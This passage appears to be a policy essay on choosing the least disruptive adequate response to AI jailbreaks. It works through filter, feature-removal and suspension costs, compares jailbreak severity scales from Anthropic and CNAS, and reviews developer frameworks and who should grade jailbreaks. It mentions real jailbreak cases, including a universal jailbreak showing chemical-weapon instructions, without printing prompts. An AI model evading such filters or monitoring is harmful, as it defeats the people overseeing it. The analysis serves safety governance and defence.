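| Filter A | 95% | 5,000 diverted | 1,500 |
| Filter B | 99% | 30,000 diverted | 9,000 |
| Remove the feature | 99.5% | 80,000 lost | 80,000 |
| Suspend the model | 100% | 1,000,000 lost | 1,000,000 |

If the threshold is 98%, filter A does not meet it, and filter B is the cheapest of the other three options. If the threshold is 99.9%, only suspension meets it, at 111 times the daily cost of filter B.

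An operator who finds it hard to defend any particular threshold can compare how much disruption each step adds per extra percentage point of misuse stopped. Moving from filter A to filter B adds 1,875 units per point, moving from filter B to removing the feature adds 142,000, and moving from removal to suspension adds 1.84 million. Very few kinds of misuse are bad enough to justify that much disruption per point.

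The operator can also run both filters and divert anything that either one flags. If the filters' mistakes are independent, 5% of 1% of the misuse gets past both, so together they stop 99.95% and meet even the higher requirement. The disruption is at most 10,500 units a day, about 1% of what suspension would cause.

Assuming that the filters fail independently is risky, since a request that fools one filter will often fool another. For the pair to stop 99.9% of misuse, filter A has to catch at least 90% of what filter B misses. If tests show that it catches only half, the pair stops 99.5%, which is too little. The operator could then remove the feature and run filter B on everything else. Filter B would need to catch only 80% of the small amount of misuse that remained, and the total cost would be at most 89,000 units a day.

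The catch rates are uncertain. If filter B missed five of 500 trial attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%, so it might not meet the 98% bar. With 20 misses in 2,000 attacks, the range narrows to roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, and the operator can be fairly confident that the filter meets the bar, at least against attacks like those in the test.

Now suppose that filter B doesn't exist yet and will take five days to build. The next review is in 90 days.

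| Plan | Cost over 90 days | Meets the 98% bar every day? |
|---|---|---|
| Use filter A for five days, then filter B | 772,500 | No |
| Remove the feature for five days, then use filter B | 1,165,000 | Yes |
| Suspend the model for five days, then use filter B | 5,765,000 | Yes |
| Remove the feature for all 90 days | 7,200,000 | Yes |

A five-day suspension causes less disruption than leaving the feature off for the whole period, though it looks drastic. Removing the feature for the same five days is better still, because it is adequate and the whole plan causes about a fifth as much disruption as the suspension plan. If the operator does suspend the model, it has to watch the schedule closely, since each day that filter B is late causes as much disruption as running it for 111 days.

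The least disruptive plan stops 98.8% of misuse on average over the 90 days, but only 95% in the first five days. Judging a plan by its average is probably adequate for spam, but not when attackers have just heard about a jailbreak and will rush to use it before the operator blocks it, or when a single success could be catastrophic.

### Grading a jailbreak

The bar in step 2 should presumably rise with the severity of the harm. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

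| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

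The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Mitchell (2026) reports two of the company's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

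Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This prevents a company from playing down its own problem after the scoring, though it could still score the axes leniently.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of programs use. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would produce the same behavior from the model, but it would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing.

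If severity is measured by what a model adds to other available tools, it falls as those tools catch up. An intervention that was proportionate in June may be excessive by December even if the model has not changed, which is another reason to set a review date. But this comparison could hide a danger that several widely available models share, since a jailbreak of any one of them would score low when measured against the others.

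According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do, which would put the capability gain at or near zero. Officials who believed the technique had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities would have scored the gain near the top of the scale. With a shared scale, both sides could at least have seen which fact they disagreed about and tested it first.

The scale grades the jailbreak but doesn't measure how disruptive the response would be. Suppose two jailbreaks are both CJS-3, but filter A is enough to stop one and only suspension will stop the other. The operator would lose 1,500 units a day in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. The grade can help decide what counts as an adequate response, but the operator still has to compare the options.

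Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that US federal agencies used to set deadlines for fixing software flaws by a severity score called CVSS, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether outsiders can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced those rules with a decision framework. According to the newsletter, a jailbreak score would likely have the same weakness, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls live infrastructure.

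CNAS proposes four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's and cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. CNAS also lists responses that range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, and recommends a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risk.

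A more severe problem calls for a faster response, but not necessarily a more disruptive one. If a simple patch completely fixes a critical jailbreak, the patch is enough. A less severe jailbreak that nobody knows how to patch may require a much more disruptive response.

### What published guidance requires

None of the main guidance for developers requires them to choose the least disruptive adequate response. O'Brien and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they advised developers to tailor restrictions to the incident "while minimizing downstream harms". They also gave a safety reason for having narrow options. Because customers come to depend on a model, a developer that can only shut it down will hesitate to do so, but one that can take smaller steps can act early as a precaution.

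They recommend that the developer, besides setting thresholds in advance, decide who has the authority to impose a restriction, arrange fallbacks for customers in safety-critical industries, and state in its contracts that it may restrict access. Some restrictions could start automatically when a failure might spread too quickly for people to react. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to support these measures. All of this is advice, and developers still have to choose their own thresholds.

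AI developers' frameworks concentrate on when to add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum's member companies identify the main risks, set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them and add safeguards if it has. A developer could follow all those steps and still choose a needlessly disruptive safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a quantitative threshold, it is hard to show that a narrower safeguard would have been enough.

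The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks, explaining whether the benefits justify them. This resembles the last step of the legal test, which weighs gains against losses, but the main text has no equivalent of the necessity step. A very broad safeguard could therefore pass even if a narrower one would have protected people equally well. The policy does provide for exempting trusted users from classifiers. In the May 2025 edition, the company promised that if required safeguards weren't ready, it would promptly reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, for example by blocking some responses, using a less capable model in a particular domain or making its monitoring more sensitive. If such measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model.

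In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules for the most advanced models. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. A lawyer might argue that "as necessary" rules out withdrawal when a restriction would be enough, but the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

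The Code's proportionality principle mainly concerns how much scrutiny and paperwork a given risk justifies, so it protects developers more than users. A more relevant passage, on innovation, encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort.

Under the Code, developers must also include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for error, for example because testers may have underestimated the model or attackers may get round its safeguards. In the worked example, this might mean requiring filter B to stop 98.5% of test attacks when the level actually needed is 98%. Anthropic uses the same term for something else, the band of harmless requests that it deliberately blocks.

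The Code's firmest deadlines are for reporting. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could meet both deadlines and still respond far too weakly or far too bluntly. The EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers finished AI products, comes closest to a binding rule requiring the least disruptive response.

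### Acting bluntly first

Some people argue that looking for the least disruptive option is a mistake when the harm is unknown and may be irreversible. Their reason is that an operator can restore a suspended model next week but can't undo an epidemic. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency stops that work before anyone has diagnosed the fault. The EU Code similarly endorses the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

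The argument is stronger than it might seem from comparing losses, because a narrow measure works only if the operator understands what the measure has to stop. Suppose, in the worked example, that somebody reports a new bypass with a 1% chance of causing 200 million units of harm a day. The expected harm is 2 million units a day, twice the loss from suspension. But if filter B works against the bypass, it removes 99% of that harm at a loss of only 9,000 units.

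Let *u* be the probability that filter B fails completely against this bypass. Suspension is then the better choice if

*u* × 2,000,000 + (1 − *u*) × 20,000 + 9,000 > 1,000,000

which is true when *u* is above about 49%. An operator that trusts the filter more than that should keep the model running. If tests later show that the chance of a severe bypass is only 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 200,000 units a day. Suspension then costs five times as much as it could possibly save, even if the filter is useless.

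Opponents of blunt measures reply that officials are slow to reverse them when the evidence changes. An official who restores a model too early may take the blame for an attack, but few people will blame one who waits another week. The suspension of Fable 5 continued well after Anthropic's first test results, and many users had moved elsewhere by the time it ended.

Blunt measures can also weaken defenders. In June Willison quoted an argument that Amazon's prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. Precaution doesn't automatically favour suspension, because if attackers break into a hospital whose security team has just lost its best tool, that harm may be irreversible too.

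Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing AI development. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This argument suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, and any rival could use it too. As a partial check, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed.

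People who favour starting with a blunt measure can answer the complaint about duration by setting an expiry date. A suspension could end automatically after five days unless someone presented new evidence for extending it. Few customers would switch permanently over five days, and the operator could exempt known defenders from the start. Opponents might say that officials will keep renewing the suspension, and that businesses won't build on a model that could become unavailable without warning. The second objection is hard to answer, but it is weaker if suspensions are rare and follow published rules.

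Precautionary action should also require a minimum level of severity, because jailbreaks are unavoidable. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every jailbreak. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing. If any jailbreak justified suspension, no advanced model would stay available for long.

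Suspending a system before trying narrower options seems justified for a few days when the harm could be severe and irreversible and the operator has no good reason to trust any of those options. After that, whoever wants to continue the suspension should have to show why the narrower options are still inadequate.

### Who should decide

An operator loses money when it restricts a model, so it has a reason to underestimate the danger. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers usually grade jailbreaks against unpublished criteria and benefit from grading them leniently. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including signs that the model would give clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many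 developers. He reports that companies dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

They suggest that fear of lawsuits may make this worse, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so. Eventually, a central clearinghouse would grade reports and pass them to every affected developer, much as the coordination centre CERT/CC has done for software flaws since 1988. Much of their evidence comes from their own experience, but it is specific, and developers could rebut it by publishing their records.

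Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint about the CJS scale, which Anthropic is drafting with other companies that develop AI models. The newsletter's author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, to run the scale. He is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so he isn't neutral on that question, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

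CNAS would have the government do the assessment. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity. That would have been much better than what happened in June 2026, when the export order went out without review by other agencies. But officials have the opposite bias from companies, because they are held responsible for attacks and seldom for the work that people couldn't do because a model was unavailable.

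Independent reviewers are less prone to either bias, but they may be too slow for an emergency. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, to comment on a risk report within 30 days, but a jailbreak might spread in hours. They are better suited to checking afterwards whether the response was adequate and whether a narrower one was available.

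It therefore makes sense to divide the decision. The operator has to act first, because only it can adjust a classifier or withdraw a feature within hours. Someone else should set the standard for an adequate response in advance and test whether the operator's response meets it. Once the operator can no longer lower the standard, its commercial interest in keeping customers will lead it to look for the least disruptive response that meets it.

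That incentive is weaker for users who bring in little money. A company could divert every virologist among its customers to a worse model and lose little revenue, so whoever checks the response should also see how it affects the hardest-hit groups.
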